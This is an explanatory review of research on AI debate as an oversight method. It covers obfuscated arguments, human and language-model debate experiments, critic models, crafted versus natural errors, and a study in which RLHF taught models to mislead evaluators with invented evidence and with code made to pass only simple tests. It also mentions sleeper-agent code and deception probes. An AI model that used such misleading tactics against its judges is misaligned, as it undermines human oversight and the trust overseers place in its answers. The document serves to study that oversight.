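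### Why length does not give a dishonest argument away

A judge who rejected every long argument that depends on all of its steps would reject honest arguments along with dishonest ones. A physicist can often answer a question quickly with concepts that took years to learn. To convince someone who lacks those concepts, the physicist has to explain each one, which makes the argument much longer. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument that would justify the same confidence to a layperson who checked every step.

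A judge cannot reject an argument just because the debater reached the conclusion another way. An honest expert who relied on intuition also has to construct a new argument for the judge, just as someone writing an obfuscated argument does.

The honest debater could instead try to persuade the judge that the opponent's argument is suspicious. A commenter proposed a separate debate on that point and was told it was the obvious next step. However, the honest debater's reason might be that they have solved many physics problems and this approach feels messy. That can be a good reason, but the judge has no easy way to check it in a debate. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics, she might find an argument fishy because arguments about energy are usually simpler than arguments about forces, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

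Such knowledge is hard to defend because the expert no longer has the evidence behind it. In principle, a model could support a rule of thumb by claiming that the rule worked well on each half of its training data, and an opponent could challenge the claim about either half. But neither debater would remember how the rule performed on each half, so the opponent would have to guess which claim to challenge, just as in an obfuscated argument.

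Obfuscation is a problem only if the honest side also depends on a fragile argument, one that a few errors can overturn. If a conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong, random checks have a good chance of exposing a false version. An example is the claim that two thirds of the papers on a topic support some conclusion. An honest debater may be able to build such an argument by combining several independent lines of evidence. Barnes and Christiano accepted that debate could handle arguments that were small or robust enough, but they believed that neither kind could justify many important decisions. They did not report how often the honest side in their physics debates could have switched to a more robust argument.

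The tactic also works when debaters write freely instead of following the structured rules. Barnes and Christiano linked to examples from several free-text debates, but they were less sure how much it helped dishonest debaters there, since a debater who can write anything can already change the subject or deliberately misread the opponent.

### How well the claim was tested

Barnes and Christiano wrote that, as far as they could tell, dishonest arguments of this kind could be constructed for all the physics questions they had been studying. They published trees for three of those questions. They did not say how many questions they had tried or how long it took to construct a tree. They also did not report how often judges accepted the dishonest answer, so there is no detection rate for the trees.

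The claim also depends on how hard the flaws are to find, and those who judged this were largely the people who had written the arguments. A commenter asked whether the team had shown the transcripts to other experts to see if they could find the flaws. The person who replied said "Not systematically" and was keen for someone to run such experiments. The commenter also wondered whether the finding was specific to physics.

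A simple experiment could have tested this. Physicists outside the project could have been given an unlabelled mix of honest and dishonest trees and an hour to mark any false step. If 20 physicists had each examined a dishonest tree and none had found the flaw, the true success rate for similar physicists would probably have been below 14%. If half had found it, the trees would have been difficult, but the honest debater would not have had to guess.

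Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team had come up with a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them", and that it seemed people could get good at writing them with practice. The trees are therefore evidence that people can write arguments whose flaws seemed hard to find to those who worked with them, but much weaker evidence that equally skilled opponents could not find the flaws.

Barnes suggested in the same discussion that models might be better than people at building such arguments. This is plausible because the method requires a debater to produce many relevant statements that the opponent cannot assess, and a language model can generate and compare far more candidates than a person can. If they are better, a detection rate measured on arguments written by people would overestimate the rate for trained debaters. Training might also make the opposing model better at finding the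 false step, but Barnes and Christiano did not train a model in either role.

A trained debater could make such arguments without knowing the procedure, as Barnes did in the Bernoulli debate. The people who wrote the trees already knew what they were trying to produce.

Barnes also ran into difficulties outside physics. In *All of Beth Barnes's Comments + Replies*, she describes debate trees she made for questions about a short story. Her team did not expect debate to work reliably on such questions. When debaters disagreed about whether a passage implied something, they often did not know why they believed that it did or didn't. This is related to obfuscation, since the honest debater again believes the right answer but cannot point to the step that settles it. Sam Bowman, another debate researcher, replied that his group was resigned to debate failing in at least some such cases. Among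 other things, they wanted to find out whether it would fail gracefully, with every debate ending in either a correct verdict or a draw.

### The search for dishonest debaters, August 2020

The team had planned a more demanding test a few months earlier. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (August 2020), Barnes asked for volunteers to play the dishonest debater and try to beat the team's trained honest debaters. The team believed then that the debater with the better answer should win if they understood why it was good and had practised the honest strategy.

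The volunteers had to be good at physics and "very good at argumentation and deception". They also had to believe that some dishonest strategy should win. Barnes wanted them to fight hard within the debates but cooperate on the rules of the experiment. Most of the questions were harder ones from the early sections of *Thinking Physics*, and a few were probability and statistics puzzles. Judges were selected from Mechanical Turk workers and had five minutes to judge the final round.

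The team also advertised for honest debaters, who would ideally work at least five hours a week for at least two months at $30 an hour. It did not offer dishonest debaters any pay at first, but it asked whether people would take part for money or prizes. The team planned to start with a small pilot, which would probably expose problems with the experiment unrelated to the debate rules. If the team fixed those and the rules still held up, it would probably recruit more adversaries or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

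Prizes would have made the test more like training than an instruction to defend a wrong answer does. Someone paid only for winning has a reason to keep changing an argument until it works, rather than stopping once it looks respectable. Prizes would still have put much less pressure on people than training puts on a model, which can go through thousands of debates, with each result changing how it argues.

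Barnes and Christiano did not report any results from this contest in their December post, such as how many debates the outside adversaries had won, or say whether the team ever offered prizes. They thanked four people who had taken part in many debates and four contractors who had taken part in experiments, but did not say whether any of them had joined in response to the call. When Barnes spoke to Filan the following April, she was no longer working on debate.

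The team reported a problem with the rules that it could not fix. By December, the condition stated in August no longer seemed to be enough. An honest debater can fully understand why their own answer is right and still not know which step of an obfuscated argument is wrong.

Barnes later suggested that it might be possible to show that obfuscated arguments can be built only in particular circumstances, and to identify those circumstances. Whoever builds such an argument has to spread the chance of error over many leaves. This is easy when the leaves are ranges that might contain a prime factor, but she thought it might often be hard in other cases, and that people might be able to tell when it is.

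Irving replied that weaker versions are probably common. If the task is to find the best possible answer, Alice can search for a while and present the best one she has found, knowing that more work might turn up a better one. Bob can usually beat her if he gets more computing power or time. The judge can therefore run the debate giving each side the extra resources in turn, and see whether the result changes. The test does not help with factoring, because the gap between making no progress and finding a factor is so wide that Bob still finds nothing with moderate extra effort. Irving thought someone would have to prove that gaps this wide occur only in problems with additional structure that the honest side can use.

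## People and models assigned to defend the wrong answer, 2022 to 2026

After the physics project ended, other researchers ran debates in which one debater again had to defend a wrong answer. These debaters did not train to persuade a judge, although some earned money for each judge they misled. In one experiment, a model kept only the most persuasive of 16 drafts. The earlier of these experiments used questions about stories instead of physics puzzles, so a quotation from the text could settle a dispute.

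### When judges could open the story

Two experiments at New York University used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In the first, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers. Each writer read a story and argued for one of two answers in at most 500 characters, with up to three short supporting quotes. For each judge who chose the answer they had defended, writers earned $0.10 if it was correct and $0.50 if it was incorrect. They did not learn which answers were correct until after the judging, so a writer who had misread the story could have defended a wrong answer believing it was right.

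The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds with the story. Accuracy varied slightly with how the researchers had picked the wrong answer, ranging from 62.5% to 70.2% for judges who saw only the story, 72.3% to 74.0% for those who also saw the writers' quotes, and 67.7% to 71.7% for those who saw the arguments as well. The quotes improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not. Judges also favoured longer arguments, even though the correct and incorrect arguments did not differ in length.

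The two sides in that experiment did not respond to each other's arguments. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave each side a counter-argument, used the better half of a pool of 32 judges, and allowed them five minutes per judgment, with the option to abstain. Judges who saw the story and quotes were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. Those who also read both rounds of arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. Paying judges more for abstaining cut wrong verdicts to about 13%, with or without the arguments.

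One question asked what an alien ship mainly wanted. The correct answer was to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's mention of its "masters" and suggested they were probably bounty hunters, since bounty hunters typically want captives unharmed. The quote was real, but the story never mentions bounty hunters. This deliberate flaw was easy to locate, and the opposing writer pointed it out.

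When Parrish and colleagues reviewed a sample of the arguments, they found that writers defending wrong answers used more varied strategies than writers defending correct ones, and sometimes took facts out of context or lied. They rated the first-round arguments by comparing each with the best one they could think of. Arguments for wrong answers averaged 7.2 out of 10, and arguments for correct answers averaged 7.5. A high rating suggests that the writers tried hard, but it doesn't rule out a better deception that neither writer nor rater thought of.

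### When judges could not

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) hid the story from the judge. The 19 participants, who alternated between debating and judging, included 12 undergraduates from the New York University debate team. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including 250 characters of quotes that the software had checked against the story. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop, losing a few points for each extra round. Participants saw the correct answer after every debate, and a separate leaderboard ranked them on how well they defended wrong answers. The dishonest debaters therefore had a reason and an opportunity to improve, though they got far less practice than a model gets in training.

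*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design with language models as debaters. The strongest debaters, copies of GPT-4-Turbo, argued for three rounds of up to 150 words each and could also use checked quotes. Both teams used consultancy, which has a single adviser, as a baseline.

| Debaters and judges | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy | Accuracy without help |
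|---|---|---|---|
| People debating, people judging (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% | About 50% (guessing) |
| GPT-4 debating, people judging (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% | About 50% (guessing) |
| GPT-4-Turbo debating, people judging (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo debating, a language model judging (Khan and colleagues) | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Every debate in the table set a correct answer against a wrong one, so the judges' accuracy is also the rate at which they detected wrong answers. In the human debates, judges rejected 84% of the wrong answers and 16% of the correct ones. With 154 debates, sampling error gives a range of about 78% to 89% for the detection rate, just short of the 90% that the OpenAI team had wanted. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than this range suggests, because the same people and stories appeared in many debates.

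Consultancy accuracy is an average over sessions with correct and wrong answers, so the detection rate has to be calculated separately. Human consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, a detection rate of 60%. If half the sessions concerned wrong answers, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges rejected about 12% of the correct ones. Adding an opponent therefore helped judges catch wrong answers, raising the detection rate by about 24 percentage points, but the false rejection rate also rose, from about 12% to 16%.

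Judges also rejected wrong answers more often when the consultant was GPT-4 (87%) than when it was a human (60%), but they rejected 26% of the correct answers GPT-4 defended as well. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges caught GPT-4 because it lied clumsily, but still could not be sure it was honest when they had not caught it lying. They add that GPT-4 may lie poorly because it was trained to be helpful and honest. A test using only GPT-4 would have greatly overestimated how well these judges could catch a skilled human consultant, and a model trained to win might be even more skilled.

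### Picking the most persuasive of 16 drafts

Besides instructing the debater, Khan and colleagues had it write 16 drafts for each turn. Another model that had not seen the story picked the draft most likely to persuade a judge. The selection did not use the correct answer, so it could favour a misleading argument as easily as a sound one.

In a tournament between 20 versions of the debaters, models were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive models. When a debater argued against a copy of itself, judges were also more accurate if the debater was strong. But in consultancy, more persuasive consultants led judges to more wrong answers.

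This is better evidence about trained debaters than a test with a fixed prompt, because the choice of arguments depended on what might win. But selection only works on arguments the model already produces fairly often. If a model uses a deceptive tactic in one draft out of 1,000, the chance that at least one of 16 drafts contains it is only about 1.6%. Training can make such a tactic common by rewarding wins. The results show that the honest side kept its advantage under mild pressure to persuade, on questions where it could quote the answer.

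### Why judges got it wrong

Michael and colleagues examined every human debate and consultancy in which the judge chose the wrong answer, and labelled the reasons for each mistake. The percentages they report are consistent with 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies. A verdict could have several labels. The table regroups the main labels by kind of mistake.

| Kind of mistake | What happened | Share of consultancy errors | Share of debate errors |
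|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | The judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | Does not apply |
| Weak honest side | The honest side did not present important evidence when needed | 20% | 46% |
| Weak honest side | The honest side did not respond to the other debater | 0% | 21% |
| Careless judging | The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
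| Careless judging | The judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| Rhetoric | The dishonest side appealed to the judge's false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Rhetoric | Style or emotion persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |
| Possibly a flaw nobody could locate | The exchange was hard to follow even for an attentive judge | 4% | 4% |

Missing evidence was the main problem in consultancies because only the consultant could quote the story. In debates, the honest debater could have supplied the evidence but often did not. Most of the other mistakes also seem avoidable. For example, a judge who stops after one round gives neither debater a chance to answer the other. Another 13% of the wrong verdicts in debates involved a faulty question or answer, so some of those verdicts may not have been errors.

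None of the labels directly describes an obfuscated argument. The closest label, for exchanges that were hard to follow, applies to only one debate. Confusion is also a poor sign of obfuscation, since an obfuscated argument may be clear at every step. Because 24 errors is a small sample, obfuscation could cause up to about 12% of the errors in similar debates even if it caused none of these.

Because honest debaters were often weak, Michael and colleagues concluded that more skilled debaters would probably improve accuracy, but they were cautious because dishonest debaters would become more skilled too. Their error analysis cannot show which effect would be larger, because it covers only the debates that the dishonest side won. The dishonest side may have missed just as many opportunities in the roughly 130 debates that the honest side won. Those are harder to spot, because a reviewer would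 have to invent a better deception and guess whether the judge would have believed it. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up on them too soon.

### Why quotations leave little room for obfuscation

Michael and colleagues reported that obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in their debates, and the task they used explains much of this result. They pointed to several differences from the OpenAI experiments, including their own use of quotes and free-form debate and the OpenAI team's choice of tricky questions to test the method's limits.

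Obfuscation depends on length, and the stories in these debates were short, averaging about 27,700 characters, or about 111 quotes of the maximum length. An honest debater could read the whole story before the debate started, whereas nobody can check every step of an argument with a million leaves. The judge saw only 3.5% of the story on average, but that was often enough because the honest debater knew which passages to quote.

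A debater's failure to quote support is also informative when the text is short. If the story had mentioned bounty hunters, the writer defending that answer could have found and quoted the passage, so the lack of a quote is strong evidence that no such passage exists. Failing to name a factor of RSA-2048 is much weaker evidence that it has none, because its factors are too hard to find.

Both teams also selected questions that suited this kind of refutation. They kept only those that every QuALITY reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. Michael and colleagues also dropped questions that one or two sentences could settle. The remaining questions left some room for interpretation, but usually not for an argument with dozens of steps.

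Quotations offer the least protection on questions of interpretation, because they prove what the text says but may not settle what follows from it. Parrish and colleagues found that questions about a story's mood, for example, often seemed debatable, and that the two sides' arguments were about equally convincing. Barnes had encountered a similar difficulty with her short-story trees. Michael and colleagues raised a related concern that a debater may be unable to reduce knowledge built up from many examples, such as an expert's intuition, to a few quotations.

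The 84% and 88% rates therefore measure how well judges catch misquotation, omission and strained readings when an informed opponent can consult the text. They are weak evidence of how often judges would catch an obfuscated argument, because debaters had few opportunities to make one in this task.

### When the judge can see the whole problem

In mathematics or programming, a judge may see everything the debaters see and still not know the answer. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton and colleagues, extended debate to mathematics, coding, logic and questions that involve images, with stronger models debating and weaker models judging. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks than in the hidden-text experiments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likewise describes judges as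 less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. It says the same of the 2023 experiment, but that is true only of the human debaters. With GPT-4, judges were slightly more accurate with consultancy.

Consultancy is a weak baseline when the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, because judges can do better with debate than with consultancy and still do no better than they would alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern in the 2024 results. When judges could see the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently make them more accurate than answering directly.

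Elasky and colleagues let the critic decide whether it agreed with a solution, rather than assigning sides. A stronger model solved each problem, a second copy of that model acted as the critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which ask a model to infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. In the baseline, the stronger model explained its solution without a critic.

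They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. Debate raised this score on three of the five pairs of models they tested:

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 compared with no critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
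| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points, not significant |

In the pairs that benefited, the critic was better at recognizing correct solutions than the judge was on its own, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once the critic had given its opinion, often just summarizing it. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. They acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

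For the three pairs that benefited, debate raised the detection rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and left the false rejection rate roughly unchanged. The flaws were the proposer's own mistakes, so this rate doesn't directly measure how often debate catches crafted or learned flaws. The critic wasn't trying to mislead anyone either and was free to agree with the answer, so it was more like an independent reviewer than a debater who has to oppose it.

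Later rounds rarely changed the verdict. Verdicts based on only the solution and the critic's first statement matched those from full debates 94% to 99% of the time. This is plausible for code, because a single input that makes a program fail proves it wrong, and the critic doesn't need to find the faulty line or refute the proposer's explanation. Similarly, a grid that breaks the proposed rule proves the rule wrong. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument usually has no such simple disproof, and a critic may not find one if a program fails only on very rare inputs.

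Elasky and colleagues say that the problem of obfuscated arguments does not directly apply to their experiments, because the theory assumes a different debate structure and particular gaps in computing power. Their protocol does differ, but a different structure alone would not stop a proposer from hiding a mistake that the critic cannot find. A better explanation for the absence of obfuscation in their results is that the tasks allow decisive checks and the proposers were trying to solve the problems.

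### Science claims without a text to quote

In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 questions about scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people. One copy defended a true statement and the other a false one, for three turns of up to 100 words. The debates had no hidden text or checked quotes. In one example, the copy defending the false statement treated supersonic passenger flight as never having got beyond exploratory research. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

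The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but the change was not significant. The debate figures are consistent with a group of 92 judges, in which case the range for final accuracy, given sampling error, would be about 47% to 67%. Combining several judges' verdicts, with more weight on confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

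Debate improved human judgment here, but the detection rate remained low. The true statement won 57.6% of the time, only about 15 percentage points more often than the false one. For Khan and colleagues' human judges, the gap was 76 points. The lack of checked quotes probably explains part of the difference, since a judge who reads two confident accounts of an unfamiliar subject can't easily tell which is invented. The judges' false beliefs matter too, and the experiments differ in too many other ways to say how much each factor contributed.

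Results were mixed when language models were the judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A weak model is therefore an uncertain stand-in for a human judge. One possible reason, given in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is that such judges may be too limited to reason about the arguments at all. A low detection rate might then mean that the judge could not follow the debate, even if the flaw was easy to find.

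Carro and colleagues also instructed each side to stay consistent with a broader true or false position, because they worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise use ambiguous wording to drift towards the same answer. The rule kept the two sides' answers distinct, but it discouraged one kind of flaw, the ambiguity that dishonest debaters had exploited in the iceberg debates.

### Instructions to deceive, but not to obfuscate

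No debaters in these experiments were told to hide a flaw where the opponent could not find it. A brief search of preprints found no experiment from 2024 to 2026 in which models received this instruction, but the search was too narrow to rule one out.

The closest match was *A Debate-Driven Experiment on LLM Hallucinations and Accuracy* (2024). It placed one "saboteur", instructed to give false but plausible answers, in a group of three to five copies of GPT-4o mini. The others knew there might be saboteurs but not which models they were. After two rounds of discussion, one of the honest models chose the group's answer. This tests whether a saboteur can mislead equally capable models, but the saboteur can follow its instruction by inventing a single fact.

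Some prompts permit deception more openly. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) gave debaters a prompt stating that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty." It also instructed them to present strong evidence and keep the judge's persona in mind. A model that follows this advice will probably choose favourable sources and tailor its argument to the judge, but it has no particular reason to build a chain of subclaims that its opponent cannot assess.

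Adding the 2020 procedure to the prompt would be easy, but checking that the model had followed it would be harder. The experimenters would need to give opponents of similar ability plenty of time to look for the false step, and count an argument as obfuscated only if those opponents usually failed to find it. Without that check, a model might write a very long argument with one obvious mistake, and the experimenters could mistake the judge's rejection of it for success against obfuscation.

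## Inserted errors compared with errors that models make by themselves, 2022 to 2026

Research on human and AI reviewers offers some evidence on whether crafted flaws are similar in kind to other errors and as hard to catch. The reviewers check summaries, programs or worked solutions without a debate. Some of the errors are crafted, and others are natural, meaning that an author made them while trying to answer correctly. A few experiments also look at errors that training produced.

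### How often reviewers catch each kind

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had human reviewers look for flaws in summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. For each text and topic, a language model wrote one summary and a person wrote two, one meant to be good and one meant to mislead. The misleading summary had to be clearly wrong, but in a way that readers would take a long time to notice, such as contradicting a detail buried in the text or leaving out something important. Its writer recorded the flaw and later checked whether the reviewers had found it.

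Reviewers found the intended flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% when they could also see up to eight critiques written by a model. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. On the model's own summaries, reviewers found something to criticize 54% of the time alone and 78% with critiques.

The 27% refers to one particular flaw, while the 54% counts any criticism, however minor, so the experiment doesn't show whether crafted flaws or natural errors are easier to find. If reviewers have an independent 27% chance of noticing each flaw, they will find at least one in 47% of summaries with two flaws and 61% of summaries with three. Each error in the model's summaries could therefore have been just as hard to find as a crafted one.

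The difference is clearer in programming. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out problems in code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. They also collected ChatGPT code with natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself and an earlier reviewer had noticed. Contractors reviewed both sets, usually spending about 50 minutes on each program. They were more likely to point out all the serious problems when the bugs were natural. The inserted bugs were harder to catch and, on average, more severe.

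However, the way McAleese and colleagues collected the two sets explains at least part of this. The natural set contained only bugs that someone had already caught. Suppose half of all natural bugs are easy and half are hard, and any reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Then 90% of the bugs that a first reviewer catches will be easy. A second reviewer will catch 82% of those bugs, but only 50% of all natural bugs.

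The selection of inserted bugs instead favored ones that were hard to catch. Contractors had to check that a critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, although McAleese and colleagues did not enforce this strictly. A bug that the critic catches 90% of the time has a 27% chance of passing this check, while one that it catches 20% of the time has a 99% chance. The result therefore compares inserted bugs that tend to be hard with natural bugs that tend to be easy, so it doesn't show that a typical inserted bug is harder to catch than a typical natural one.

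People clearly miss some natural errors. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. The set of natural bugs that people had already caught would have excluded errors like these.

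### When judges are readier to reject

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, published sets of worked solutions in which experts had marked or described the errors. They asked five language models to judge whether each solution was correct. One set contains natural errors, namely GPT-4's own wrong answers to medical exam questions. The errors in three other sets are crafted:

- **Science:** GPT-4 drafted arguments for wrong answers to graduate-level questions, and experts revised most of them to make the errors subtler.
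- **Theorems:** GPT-4 put an error into a correct solution to a problem in mathematics, science or finance, and the researchers checked and corrected the result.
- **Code:** GPT-4 added a subtle bug to a correct program. The researchers kept programs whose bug GPT-4 then failed to notice.

The first figure in each cell is the detection rate, and the second is the false rejection rate.

| Judge | Medical (natural) | Science (crafted) | Theorems (crafted) | Code (crafted) |
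|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% / 6% | 96% / 62% | 94% / 47% | 90% / 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% / 5% | 92% / 42% | 95% / 32% | 93% / 19% |
| GPT-4o | 48% / 2% | 75% / 34% | 82% / 29% | 58% / 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% / 0% | 68% / 46% | 85% / 35% | 64% / 29% |
| o3-mini | 78% / 0% | 96% / 45% | 99% / 23% | 98% / 3% |

Every model detected the natural errors at a lower rate than any of the crafted ones, whereas McAleese and colleagues found the opposite with people. But every model also rejected far fewer correct medical answers than correct science solutions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught nearly all the flawed science solutions partly because it also rejected most of the correct ones.

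Claude 3.7 Sonnet's detection rate minus its false rejection rate was 74 points on the medical answers and 50 on the science solutions. All five models had a larger difference on the medical answers, although for Llama the gap was under 2 points. Three models had a larger difference on the medical answers than on the theorem solutions, and two had a smaller one. The low detection rates on natural errors are therefore due in large part to the judges' reluctance to reject answers, and do not show that natural errors are harder to tell from correct work.

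The errors also come from different subjects, medicine and programming. A single clinician rejected 44% of the flawed medical answers and 8% of the correct ones, while human programmers rejected 98% of the faulty programs and 1% of the correct ones. Medicine often has no equivalent of a failing software test, which could easily affect the results more than whether the errors were natural or crafted.

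Recchia and colleagues also chose the medical questions so that GPT-4 would get 80% of them wrong. A judge with the same gap in its knowledge may accept the wrong answer however it is argued. A debater assigned a wrong answer may get one that the judge already knows is wrong, and then even a subtle argument is unlikely to persuade it. In debate training where a model argues with a copy of itself, the copy is likely to share any false belief behind a natural error. A test with assigned wrong answers could miss this problem if the opponent knows the correct answer from the start.

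A fairer experiment would keep the question and the wrong answer fixed. Researchers could take the wrong options that GPT-4 chose in the medical set, tell another author to defend them, and give both sets of arguments to the same judges. Any difference in the detection rate would come from how the author argued, not from the subject or the choice of answer.

### Whether they are the same kinds of error

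Two sets of errors can be equally hard to catch but have little in common. McAleese and colleagues wrote that their inserted bugs had a "quite different" distribution from natural model errors. This is unsurprising, because people had inserted them. Based on an analysis of faulty programs from language models and a survey of programmers, *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) reports that the models' bugs generally differed from people's. The exceptions were misunderstandings of the task and failures to handle unusual inputs, which were more like human bugs and harder to diagnose and fix.

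Most of CriticGPT's training data contained inserted bugs. Before McAleese and colleagues added a search step that produced longer critiques, CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT was greater on inserted bugs than on natural ones. It had learned not to mention many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On natural bugs, its critiques could even be less complete than ChatGPT's, although McAleese and colleagues attributed this partly to ChatGPT's longer training and to CriticGPT's greater caution about making claims.

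The final version of CriticGPT, with the search step, probably had a smaller lead over people on natural bugs than on inserted ones. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time for natural bugs and more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs.

Inserted bugs were still useful for training, even if they were not typical of the errors that the critic would meet later. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics without them, the critics did much worse on both kinds of bug in an automated evaluation. The researchers suspected that this was because raters agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for.

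The same thing could happen to a critic in a debate. If its training rewards it for finding crafted flaws, it may stop raising other objections that are rarely rewarded. A test with the same sort of crafted flaws would then give a high detection rate without revealing the errors that the critic now misses.

### Errors that training produces

Natural errors also differ from learned flaws, because a model that makes an unintended mistake may not be particularly good at making it convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when training rewards outputs that look right. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people would rate highly, usually with an automatic substitute for their ratings.

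Wen and colleagues used questions about long passages from QuALITY and a set of programming problems. For the passages, they first taught a small language model to imitate the answers and arguments from Michael and colleagues' experiment, which also used QuALITY. They then trained it with one of two reward models. One predicted how people would judge answers to QuALITY questions, and the other predicted which of two chatbot replies users would prefer. For programming, a solution earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated the evaluators, who usually wrote only a few simple tests.

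People then judged outputs from before and after this training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage, which they could consult, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. The table covers the questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Detection rate before training | Detection rate after training |
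|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of QuALITY answers | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Wen and colleagues compared natural errors with learned flaws and found that people caught the learned flaws much less often. Training hardly made the model's answers more accurate. After the model was trained with the first reward model, people judged its answers wrongly 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They put in no less effort than before, using the full three minutes on passages and spending slightly longer on programs. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for being correct, its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the problem.

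The comparison uses the same questions throughout, so it is much less confounded than a comparison of medicine with physics. But it does not measure the detection rate for flaws that the same model writes when told to mislead. The drop of 18 to 24 percentage points therefore does not show how far a test with crafted flaws would overestimate the detection rate. The models also had only about 7 billion parameters, so the size of the drop may be different for current models.

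Learned and crafted flaws can be of the same general kind, at least on the reading questions. The trained model invented evidence more convincingly, picked out misleading passages, kept its argument consistent and used subtle errors about cause and effect. Writers in Parrish and colleagues' experiments had also taken facts out of context and lied when defending wrong answers. The resemblance may arise partly because the model had first learned to argue by imitating people in a debate experiment. In a debate, quotation checks would block the invented quotes, and an opponent could point out the misleading ones. The low detection rates apply to judges working without that help.

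The programming flaws were less like ordinary planted bugs. The trained model wrote programs with fewer separate functions and more complicated structure. The evaluators found these harder to read, so they relied on tests, which the programs passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set of tests for the problem. The program from before training passed 58.3% of the full set but was easy to reject. Someone who edits a subtle bug into a good program would be unlikely to produce one like the trained model's, which was less correct than the earlier program but better suited to how the evaluators checked programs.

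Wen and colleagues then tested whether a detector for intended deception would also work on their model. The detector was a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity instead of its output. An earlier version by other researchers scored 99.3% at spotting flawed code from a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write such code when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. A score of 50% is guessing, and 100% means the probe always ranks a flawed program as more suspicious than a sound one. The best version of the probe did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model, which had learned to mislead through RLHF.

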